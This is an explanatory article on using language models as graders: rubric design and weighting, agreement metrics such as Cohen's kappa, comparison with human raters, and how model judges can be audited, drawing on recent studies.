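# Language models as judges: auditability, calibration against human raters and the limits of automated grading

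## How a language model grades written answers

A language model judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) instructed to grade writing, usually another model's answer. It receives the answer with a written standard, called the rubric, and returns a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two answers. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Before 2023, written answers mostly went to human raters or to simple programs that looked for the right words. Language model judges have since taken over a large share of that work, mainly because the programs reject too many good answers and human raters cost too much.

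### What programs miss and what people cost

The simplest automatic grader, called exact match, marks a response correct if its text is identical to the stored answer. This works as long as the response is a single letter or number in an agreed format, but it becomes unreliable when models write freely. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", but a model may well write "the FBI". *PoTRE* (2026) lists correct responses that exact match rejected: 7/5 where the stored answer was 1.4, "Option I" where it was "I", and "Aspergillosis", a particular fungal infection, where it was "Fungal infection".

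Programmers can fix some of this by writing software that recognizes that 7/5 equals 1.4. But as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, a sentence has too many paraphrases to list. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, counted the grading errors on 141 short factual answers, of which human annotators had judged 115 correct. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115. A looser program, which only required the response to contain the stored answer, rejected 19 but also accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers. These were trivia questions with stored answers, but a legal memo or a piece of medical advice has no stored answer to match.

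Benchmark builders long avoided grading written answers by using multiple choice, but the options themselves contain clues to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick an option without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with ten options per question, where guessing gets 10%.

Human grading is slow, and experts are expensive. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers grade model-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score one answer against a rubric and 1.9 minutes to choose the better of two. The roughly 3,000 judgments took 242 hours, which the researchers valued at about $48,500 (some of the lawyers donated their time). Oncologists can cost more, and *Metric Match* (2026) puts their labelling at up to $500 an hour. Crowdworkers charge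 far less, but some of their labels are unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), they cost $41 per 100 examples, and $93 per 100 once the researchers had dropped the unusable workers.

A model can be nearly a hundred times cheaper than human raters for short texts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, reports a cost of 8.3 cents per human label and a tenth of a cent per GPT-5.2 label. Longer texts cost more to grade, but still not much. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports written by AI agents, 2,304 model gradings cost $629, or 27 cents each. Checking the model judges against people took ten PhD-level annotators for just 12 reports, because the reports involved 3,695 separate rubric decisions, each of which needed two independent labels.

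How much money a language model saves compared with crowdworkers depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that annotating an example costs a quarter of a cent with a model that researchers run themselves and 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to what crowdworkers cost in the same study.

### What goes in and what comes out

A judge needs no special training. Any capable general-purpose model will do, and the prompt makes it a judge. Here is an invented one:

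> You are grading advice to a tenant. Decide each criterion separately. For each, write one sentence of reasoning and then PASS or FAIL.
>
> Task: A tenant moved out on 3 March. The contract gives the landlord 30 days to return the deposit. Tell the tenant when the deadline is and what to do if it passes.
>
> Answer to grade: "Your landlord has a month, so expect the money by 3 April. If it doesn't come, send a written demand and keep a copy."
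>
> Criterion 1: names the correct deadline (2 April).
>
> Criterion 2: gives a concrete step to take if the deadline passes.

The judge might return:

> Criterion 1: The answer gives 3 April, which is a day late. FAIL.
>
> Criterion 2: The answer recommends a written demand. PASS.

The prompt contains the task, the answer, the rubric (the two criteria) and an instruction about the output format. The capitalised words are the verdicts, and the sentence before each one is the rationale. Because the format is fixed, an ordinary program can collect thousands of verdicts and add them up. A keyword search could have handled the first criterion but not the second, since a tenant can take many different steps and an answer can describe each of them in many ways.

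Many real prompts are vaguer than this. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a set of prompts that other researchers widely copied. Under the prompt for single answers, the judge must consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", give a brief explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. Early models had trouble following the required format. Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, broke it in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt.

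### Scoring, comparing and checking against a reference

Zheng and colleagues distinguished three ways to use a judge, and their terms are still in use. The tenant example is single-answer grading, in which the judge reads one answer and returns a score or a pass. The work grows in proportion to the number of answers. The weakness of this method is that an absolute score has no fixed reference point. An answer that gets a 7 from one judge model may get a 6 from its successor, and two answers of slightly different quality can both get a 7.

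In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This can reveal smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 per question with six models to 190 with twenty. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers, it reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. In their main experiments, they therefore ran every comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

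Reference-guided grading adds a known good answer to the prompt. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reprints a typical instruction for science olympiad problems, which tells the judge to mark the attempt correct if it matches the reference or is equivalent to it, allowing for rounding, units and alternative names, and to output only YES or NO. The reference makes grading much easier because the judge no longer has to solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on mathematics questions, using an agreement scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek's 671 billion, reached 0.97 with the reference.

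The judging model can write the reference itself. GPT-4 accepted a wrong mathematics answer in 14 of 20 trials with Zheng and colleagues' default prompt, but in 3 of 20 when they first had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then pasted its solution into the prompt.

A reference can also lead a judge to the wrong grade. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that a dataset's reference list marked wrong but that their annotators found correct after looking up the facts. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers an average of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also received facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. References are unsuitable for some tasks because checking an answer directly is easier than comparing it with a reference. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a request to draw a network that contains a loop. Anyone can see whether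 the drawing has a loop, but matching it to one stored drawing is a hard computational problem.

The forms mix freely. The "2 April" in the tenant rubric is a small reference answer inside a criterion.

### The study that made judges standard

Several groups were trying out model judges in early 2023, and a study by Zheng and colleagues, mostly at UC Berkeley, measured how often such a judge agreed with people. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person picked the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two randomly chosen people.

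That comparison has been widely cited, usually without its conditions. The 85% figure covers only the 859 of 1,343 votes in which neither side declared a tie. On first questions with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random votes would agree 33% of the time. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% when they were close to almost 100% when one was far better.

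GPT-4's agreement rate of 85% with people, against 81% between people, also does not mean that it was a better rater than a person. Zheng and colleagues explain why in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Any rater that reliably sides with the majority will therefore beat the human figure. Individual people matched the majority vote 90% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 85% of the time, although people had a small advantage because each person's own vote helps form the majority.

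The votes recorded which answer people preferred, and the researchers acknowledged they had largely left safety aside. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could predict which of two 2023 chatbot answers a graduate student would prefer, but much weaker evidence that a judge can tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one.

Language models now judge written answers in research, safety testing, commercial products and training. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of research on long-form text generation, half of the papers read by hand used model judges. Benchmarks such as *DRBench Pro* also use them for scoring. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, describes automated evaluations, often with a model as grader, as "increasingly central" to measuring AI capabilities. In safety testing, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable,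 Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used judges to check replies to users who showed signs of psychosis, with criteria such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Companies use judges to evaluate the output of live products, in hundreds of documented deployments according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). Judges' verdicts can also be used to train models. Yang and colleagues describe using rubric scores as rewards, and *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) considers training on a judge's preferences between answers.

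### Four ways to count agreement

Whether a judge is good enough for any of these jobs is usually a question about how well it matches people. Suppose a judge and a careful human rater each grade the same 100 answers, with these results:

| | Human: good | Human: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two give the same grade, 84 plus 4 out of 100, or 88%. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, 84 of 90, or 93%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, 4 of 10, or 40%. This judge passes 6 of the 10 bad answers, which can't be seen from the 88% alone. A program that passed every answer would have higher raw agreement, at 90%.

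Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the agreement would have happened by luck. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Both raters pass 90% of answers. If they assigned those grades at random, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. The observed agreement of 88% is 6 points above chance, out of a possible 18, so kappa is 6/18 = 0.33. The program that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

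The same raw agreement can be much stronger evidence that raters are consistent when good and bad answers are about equally common, because raters would then agree less often by chance. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable AI behaviour, pairs of human raters agreed on 88.9% of cases with a kappa of 0.76, which implies they would have agreed on only about 54% by chance.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction, understating agreement when nearly every label is the same. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.067, because they labelled almost everything "correct" and chance agreement was therefore very high. The paper also reports an adjusted kappa that treats the two labels as equally common, which was 0.85. But this adjustment can make a poor judge look reliable.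 It gives 0.76 for the table above, where the judge misses six bad answers in ten.

Sensitivity, the share of right answers a grader accepts, and specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, measure the two kinds of error separately. On a later set of answers from Feng and colleagues, exact match had a sensitivity of 18% and a specificity of 99%. A pass-or-fail judge with access to the references had a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 97%, so it was slightly more likely than exact match to accept a wrong answer but far less likely to reject a right one.

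Agreement figures also depend on which cases they include. Norman and colleagues reran MT-Bench with 21 newer judges and found raw agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, a gap they attribute to chance agreement. Chance can't explain most of the gap, because at the one-in-three chance rate they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. More likely, their raw figures leave out ties and their kappas include them. At the same chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 with ties included.

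## Rubrics: writing a standard that a model can apply

Two lawyers can disagree about whether something is "a good legal answer" without either being able to show where the other went wrong. A rubric replaces that question with smaller ones that are easier to settle.

Rubrics come from education, and they differ in how finely they divide the grading. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which ask for one overall grade, from analytic rubrics, which ask for a separate score on each quality, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. The MT-Bench prompt that asks for a single rating from 1 to 10 is holistic, while the tenant rubric is atomic because it has two pass-or-fail criteria.

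### From a vague standard to separate decisions

A rubric writer usually starts by naming the parts of a good answer. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal work, divides case analysis into the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes. These headings are still too broad, since "the reasoning is sound" is almost as vague as "the answer is good". The writer then breaks each part into single claims. For the tenant, "handles the deadline well" might become two criteria, "names 2 April" and "explains that the 30 days run from 3 March". If one criterion required both, an answer with the right date and no explanation would meet only half of it, and the judge would have to guess which half mattered.

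A rubric also has to cover things the question didn't ask for. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long research reports, gives the example of a question about a medical treatment, where a good answer mentions side effects even if nobody asked about them. Such unstated expectations make up 39.4% of the benchmark's criteria, according to Chen and colleagues. Finding them took three experts for each of the 101 prompts. One drafted the criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made the final changes. The benchmark has 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours to build, or roughly an hour per criterion.

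When a quality comes in degrees, the rubric's author describes each level, because "Rate the clarity from 0 to 2" leaves the judge to decide what a 1 means. In the tenant rubric, an answer could score 2 if the tenant can act on it without looking anything up, 1 if the tenant has to look up one thing, and 0 if the tenant still doesn't know what to do.

Extra grading levels create more room for disagreement. Sharma and colleagues had three judge models grade every criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. They compared the verdicts with expert grades twice, first with all three levels and then with partial verdicts counted as failures. They measured agreement using macro F1, which gives rare and common verdicts equal weight and is 1 for a perfect match. It was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Some of that difference arises because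 a judge with three options has more ways to be wrong, so the result doesn't show that partial credit is useless.

### Points, penalties and the final score

Naming the deadline matters more than explaining it, so the author gives each criterion a weight. Sharma and colleagues use whole numbers from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something an answer must have, and a weight of 1 to 3 marks something that would improve it. Negative weights are penalties for faults such as false statements or padding. The score is the number of points earned divided by the total of the positive weights:

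$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met, 0 if not, and 0.5 for a partial verdict if the rubric allows one.

Suppose a model tells the tenant: "The landlord has 30 days from 3 March, so your deposit is due by 2 April. If it hasn't arrived by then, send a written demand. You will get the full amount back."

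| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the correct deadline (2 April) | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Explains that the 30 days run from 3 March | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Gives a concrete step to take if the deadline passes | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Tells the tenant to keep proof of that step | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| Promises that the tenant will get the full deposit back | −3 | Met | −3 |

The answer earns 5 + 2 + 3 + 0 − 3 = 7 of 12 possible points, a score of 0.58. The last criterion describes a fault, so a verdict of "met" subtracts points. Without the rash promise, the answer would have scored 0.83.

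A judge sometimes can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion. If the answer had referred to an attached letter that the judge never received, the advice about keeping proof might have been in the letter. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software package for grading with rubrics, lets the judge return "cannot assess" in such cases, and the rubric's author chooses in advance how that affects the score. Counting the criterion as zero leaves the score at 7/12, or 0.58. Half credit makes it 8/12, or 0.67. Dropping the criterion also removes its 2 points from the denominator, which gives 7/10, or 0.70. This setting, which few readers of a benchmark will look at, can therefore change the same answer's score by 12 points out of 100.

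A weighted sum also scores each criterion independently, even though the criteria often depend on one another. An answer that told the tenant to send the demand to the wrong person would fail the third criterion but could still earn 2 points on the fourth for advising the tenant to keep a copy. Chen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of simple sums. The rubric's author can fix it by awarding points for the fourth criterion only when the third is met.

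All-pass grading replaces the sum with a pass or fail. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and has none of the listed faults, so the tenant answer fails. The same answers can look much worse when graded this way. Rao and Callison-Burch graded a small model's responses to 81 prompts, from a set with about seven criteria per prompt. The average weighted score was 0.756, but only 21 of the 81 responses met every criterion.

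The judge's mistakes also matter more under all-pass grading than under weighted scoring. Suppose a judge decides each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A flawless answer then has a 77% chance of passing a rubric with five criteria (0.95⁵) and a 26% chance with 26 criteria, the average in *ResearchRubrics*. Under weighted scoring, one wrong verdict out of 26 would usually move the score by a few points.

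The case for all-pass grading is that a weighted score can hide a serious failure. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% might mean an answer lacks something essential, or has all the essentials but lacks polish. All-pass grading is most defensible when the list is short and every item on it is essential.

### What tests of design choices found

Rubric writers have to choose a numerical scale for any criterion that isn't a yes-or-no question. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They compared the average human and model scores using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one group ranks the items differently or scores consistently higher. Agreement was highest on the 0-to-5 scale, at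 0.853, compared with 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale and 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale.

This is a weak reason to use 0 to 5 by default. The longest scale did almost as well as the shortest, so agreement doesn't fall steadily as the scale gets longer. Raters could also give fractional scores, so the study compared ranges of numbers rather than the number of levels. The 0-to-5 scale did best on four of the six benchmarks, with only 25 items from each. The 0-to-10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and 0 to 100 did best on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The task affected agreement far more than the scale did. On the 0-to-5 scale, agreement ranged from 0.517 for MT-Bench to 0.905 for the sentence comparisons.

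Changes to the wording and presentation of a rubric can have larger effects. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to grade student essays and check whether models' answers followed instructions. The human grades came from existing datasets, so only the models saw the edited rubrics. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of answers. It is 1 if they always agree on the order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated.

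For the essays, the edited rubric added context and three scored example essays, and the judge received each criterion in a separate request. GPT-4o agreed with people more on every criterion than when it received the original criteria all at once. The gain was negligible for some criteria and large for others, such as word choice in one set of essays, where tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Llama gained less, and on some criteria it agreed with people less when given the examples and context than with separate requests alone.

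Other tests of examples found small gains. Sharma and colleagues added a brief "(e.g., ...)" to each criterion, and agreement with experts rose by 1 to 4 points. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge five graded examples before it marked college chemistry answers, and its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of its 819 decisions but introduced 32 new errors.

Separate requests made the biggest difference when judges checked whether answers followed instructions. GPT-4o's tau with human raters was 0.464 with one request per criterion and 0.167 with all the criteria in one request. Llama's figures were almost the same. When the judges saw all the criteria together, they leaned heavily towards answering yes. Separate requests are also a common remedy for the halo effect, where a general impression of an answer affects the score for each criterion.

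Grading one criterion at a time may matter less with newer models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three judges from the latest generation of fast, cheap models made 5,003 decisions both that way and with the whole rubric in view. The study mainly tested whether even cheaper classifiers could replace such judges, and its conclusion was the same with both methods.

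Splitting a standard into criteria doesn't always improve grading. In Huynh and colleagues' instruction test, a single overall score agreed with people better (0.536) than separate yes-or-no criteria did (0.464), perhaps because scoring by the share of "yes" answers gives every instruction equal weight. On the essays, splitting helped GPT-4o most where the original rubric required raters to weigh many things at once. Where that rubric was simpler, most of the separate criteria did worse than the overall grade. The researchers conclude that complex rubrics lower agreement, which is plausible, but they compared only three essay assignments, which also differed in other ways.

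Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, found similarly mixed results. They compared a checklist with a single overall score, measuring agreement with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. With GPT-4o as the judge, the checklist was much better on summaries (0.328 against 0.167), about the same on argumentative essays (0.447 against 0.443) and worse on essays by learners of English (0.206 against 0.284). Their own method reached 0.415, 0.712 and 0.537 on the same tasks. It uses a fixed checklist, requires evidence for each decision and then adjusts the scores to fit 200 human-graded examples. The competing methods did not have this adjustment in this comparison, so much of the gain may have come from the human grades.

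Criteria that a model has written or expanded can make grading less accurate. When Sharma and colleagues had a model add qualifiers and examples to their experts' criteria, agreement with experts on pass-or-fail verdicts fell by 19 to 22 points. They suspect that the longer versions had drifted from the original meaning. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% of the time with a rubric that a model had written without special care. Such rubrics tend to overemphasize format and length and to omit unstated requirements, such as whether a plan is feasible. Rewording a rubric until different judges agree is not enough either, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that this raised agreement among the judges but not with people.

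### Autorubric and LLM-Rubric

*Autorubric* combines most of these choices in one program. The user writes the criteria and gives each a weight. A criterion can be a yes-or-no question, a set of ordered levels or a set of unordered categories (such as "too short", "about right" and "too long"). The program sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request, shuffles the order of the options in case the judge favours the first one, and asks for a verdict with a short explanation. Several judge models can vote on each criterion. The program then applies the weighted formula and raises any score below 0 to 0.

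Rao and Callison-Burch tested it on 100 chatbot conversations with six criteria each. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the reference label for factual accuracy 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Compared with a bare version, the safeguards (shuffling and graded examples) raised accuracy by only 3.1 points for Gemini (to 60%), 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano (to 51%) and 0.2 for a small Llama model (to 19%). These figures come from single runs. A language model also wrote the conversations and their reference labels, so the test is weak evidence about agreement with people.

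In *Autorubric*, the rubric's author decides how much each criterion counts. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) learns this from human grades instead. Its rubric has nine questions about conversations between a user and a technical support assistant. Eight cover particular qualities, such as conciseness and citation quality, and the ninth asks how satisfied the user would be overall, from 1 to 4. The judge, GPT-3.5, answered each question separately. The program recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer (say, 60% for a 3 and 30% for a 4), not just the answer it chose.

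A small neural network then used all these probabilities to predict how a particular person would answer. Some of its parameters were shared by all raters and others were specific to one, so it could learn that one person rarely gives a 4 and another cares about brevity. The researchers trained it on 741 gradings that 24 people gave to conversations with simulated users, and tested it on conversations that real people had with the assistant. Its typical error (root mean square) in predicting overall satisfaction was less than half a point, about half that of the judge's raw score. Adjusting only the raw overall score still gave poor predictions, so the eight narrower questions added useful information.

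The drawbacks are that the system needs human grades before it can start and that its weighting is hard to read. Anyone can see from the tenant rubric that the deadline is worth 5 points and dispute it, but a neural network has no readable line that states what a criterion is worth.

### What a list of criteria can leave out

The main objection to rubrics is that they may omit the best thing about an answer. Experienced lawyers recognize persuasive force or good strategic judgment when they see it, but they may be unable to reduce these qualities to yes-or-no questions in advance. A model that follows the rubric will then give no credit for them.

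Yang and colleagues tested this in a study of legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality by asking for more or less of qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Lawyers scored some answers against rubrics written by legal experts and compared others in pairs. The average rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. In about three quarters of cases, answers from different levels earned the same points on a given criterion. Comparisons also beat rubrics for all eight model judges tested.

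The correlations make the gap between comparisons and rubric scores look wider than it was for individual judgments. Individual comparisons favoured the intended answer 66.9% of the time and individual rubric scores 54.2%, where chance is 50%. Each task's ranking of three levels pooled about 50 judgments, and pooling can turn a modest but consistent advantage into a nearly perfect ranking.

Length explains part of the remaining advantage. The answer meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so Yang and colleagues generated versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones and asked lawyers to judge 300 of the pairs again. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimated that about 66% of the better answers' original advantage was associated with length. Not all of that is necessarily bias, since a longer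 legal answer may contain more analysis, and the rewritten answers may have improved in substance when they were lengthened.

These particular rubrics may also have contributed to the problem. They were written to check for specific content in each task, not to measure the depth or nuance that the researchers varied. Penalties caused some of the trouble for one model judge, GPT-5.4. It gave better answers more positive points but then cancelled the gain with deductions, and its rankings improved substantially when the researchers ignored the deductions. Removing penalties made little difference to the lawyers' rankings. A different set of criteria might do better, but the study didn't test one.

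Chen and colleagues also cite a mathematical version of the objection, a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria there is some standard of quality with which its scores have no correlation. This is a good argument against using one general rubric for every task, but a much weaker one against a rubric written for a single question, where the writer knows roughly what a good answer has to do. Even then, the writer can choose the wrong criteria. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared rubric scores with business sales. Some of the criteria had almost no relation to whether a sale followed, and including them in the total diluted the useful ones.

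Comparisons also have a drawback. If a lawyer compares two memos, the record shows which one the lawyer preferred but not why. A rubric shows which criterion lost points, so someone else can check that decision. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two by having the person or model use a rubric to guide the comparison.

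## Auditability: what can be checked about a model judge and about a human rater

Checking which criterion lost points is only one part of auditing a grade. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can inspect, repeat and test how a grade came about. It consists of five abilities, and a grader can offer some of them without the others. Take the answer that told a tenant to expect the deposit by 3 April, a day late:

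| Ability | What an auditor would do |
|---|---|
| Reading the full instruction | Obtain everything the grader worked from: the criteria, any examples, and the rule that turns verdicts into a score |
| Repeating the grade | Submit the same answer twenty times and count how often the verdict on the deadline changes |
| Changing one feature | Correct the date to 2 April, leave every other word alone, and see whether only that verdict changes |
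| Tracing the score | Find which criterion cost the answer its points, and why |
| Fixing the version | Come back in a year and give the same answer to the same grader |

### A model judge and a trained rater compared

A model judge's prompt contains all the instructions it receives for the task. Human raters also get written guidelines, but they learn much of the job from training sessions, marked examples and colleagues, and an auditor can read only the guidelines.

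The prompt alone isn't enough to reproduce a model's score. *JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends that benchmark builders also report the range of the scale, how they extract the score from the judge's output, and whether any averages come from the scores the judge wrote or from the probabilities it gave each possible score. The result also depends on the program that reads the verdicts. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) required a strict output format, and a small model called Devstral Small 2 wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in extra formatting marks. The researchers counted all 211 as invalid and reported no quality results for that model. Another team might have stripped the marks and published a score. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats records of such failures, and of how the program handled them, as part of a judge's reliability.

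The clearest practical advantage of models is that they can grade the same essay repeatedly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each. The whole study, which also covered 1,400 essays in English, took 110,571 requests and cost about $460. Human grading at that scale would be far too slow and expensive. A person who regrades an essay may also remember the first grade, in which case the second isn't independent.

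A model's repeated grades can still differ because models usually choose their words with some randomness. The service Sunkavalli used offered no way to control it. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that when model judges scored an identical test, the results changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. An auditor can measure this variation by sending more requests. Averaging the grades makes the score more stable, but Sunkavalli found that it doesn't make the score more accurate.

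Changing one feature is the most informative of the five tests because it shows what caused a verdict. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five models for several biases. Formatting bias, mostly a preference for headings and bullet points over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 across the models. Bias from the order of the answers was at most 0.04, although order often changed GPT-4's verdicts in 2023.

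A good judge also has to respond when the substance changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on both kinds of edit. They scored 0.945 for staying steady when only the surface changed, but 0.319 for responding when the claim changed. They usually noticed when a claim became broader but largely missed it when one became more definite, such as when "may" was changed to "will".

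Researchers can test how an edit affects human raters on average by showing the edited answer to a different group, as Yang and colleagues did with lengthened legal answers. They can't test whether a particular rater would have graded a particular answer differently, since anyone who has seen the original will recognize the edited copy. Human grades may need this kind of test as much as model grades do. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that predictors using only surface form reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. That doesn't prove that surface form swayed the voters, because better answers may also look different.

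Whether a score can be traced to a criterion depends more on the rubric than on who applies it. Rao and Callison-Burch make their judge give a reason with every verdict, and a human rater could fill in the same form, though many don't. *Dear DfE… Show Your Workings* (2025), an article from the British higher education think tank HEPI, argues that university markers should tell students which part of the rubric earned which grade. It suggests giving each part a colour and highlighting the matching passages in the essay. A model can do this quickly for thousands of essays, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined the score.

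An auditor can keep using the same version of a model only by having a copy of it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has released the trained network, and run it for years. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic host their main models on their own or their partners' computers, and users request a model by a name that may later refer to a different version. A model can also become unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's twelve judges did when its provider restricted access halfway through the study. Sunkavalli noticed quickly because every judge was regularly rescoring the same 12 essays. Human raters can't be kept the same either, because they get tired, gain experience and leave.

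### What people offer that models may not

An auditor can question a human rater. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon describe how their company, No More Marking, uses AI to judge children's writing. When Christodoulou reviewed the largest disagreements between human and AI judges, she found that most occurred because someone had pressed the wrong button or been misled by bad handwriting. A person can admit such a mistake and correct it. A model will also explain an old verdict when asked, but it normally has no record of the original grading beyond the text that someone pastes back in.

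This advantage is easy to exaggerate, since people can also invent reasons for a judgment after making it. Christodoulou has suggested that human markers may be as much of a black box as AI ones. She still wants people involved, because students should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate. At No More Marking, people make 10% of the judgments, so every piece of writing gets two human readings. The company sells AI-assisted marking, so it has an interest in presenting its judges well.

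People can also be held responsible for a grade. A regulator can require an examiner or exam board to explain a mark and correct it, while a model faces no consequences for a wrong one. *Principles of AI use in marking*, published by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, notes that using AI alone to determine a student's mark breaks the regulator's rules. Whoever deploys a model judge can accept responsibility for its grades, but must do so deliberately.

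The third advantage is that an organizer can recruit people with different backgrounds. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not, and another which found that annotators' demographics influence which texts they label as hate speech. A panel of people with different backgrounds can reveal that a criterion has more than one defensible reading. This only works if someone records who the raters were, and the paper notes that datasets often omit this information.

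### The argument for rubric judges

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, makes an early case for written standards. Anyone can read a page of principles, but developers at the time usually trained chatbots on tens of thousands of human preference labels, each recording which of two responses a person thought better. The labels often stayed private. Even when a company published them, Bai and colleagues argued, nobody could "feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information".

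They therefore replaced the human labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles. A model received two responses and a principle, and chose the response that fitted the principle better. The researchers used these choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, to train a second model to score responses, and then used the scores to train the chatbot. They also tried having the judging model reason in writing before it chose, hoping this would make its decisions easier to follow.

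Comparing labels with principles is a little unfair to the human method. Crowdworkers also worked from a short instruction, to pick the more helpful or more harmless response, and the model that applied the principles also produced a large set of labels that nobody could easily summarize. The written principles make training more understandable only if the model's labels follow from them more closely than the crowdworkers' labels followed from their instruction. Bai and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem. They described the labels as the model's "interpretations" of the principles, which they had chosen in a fairly ad hoc way, and said that more automation might obscure how decisions are made.

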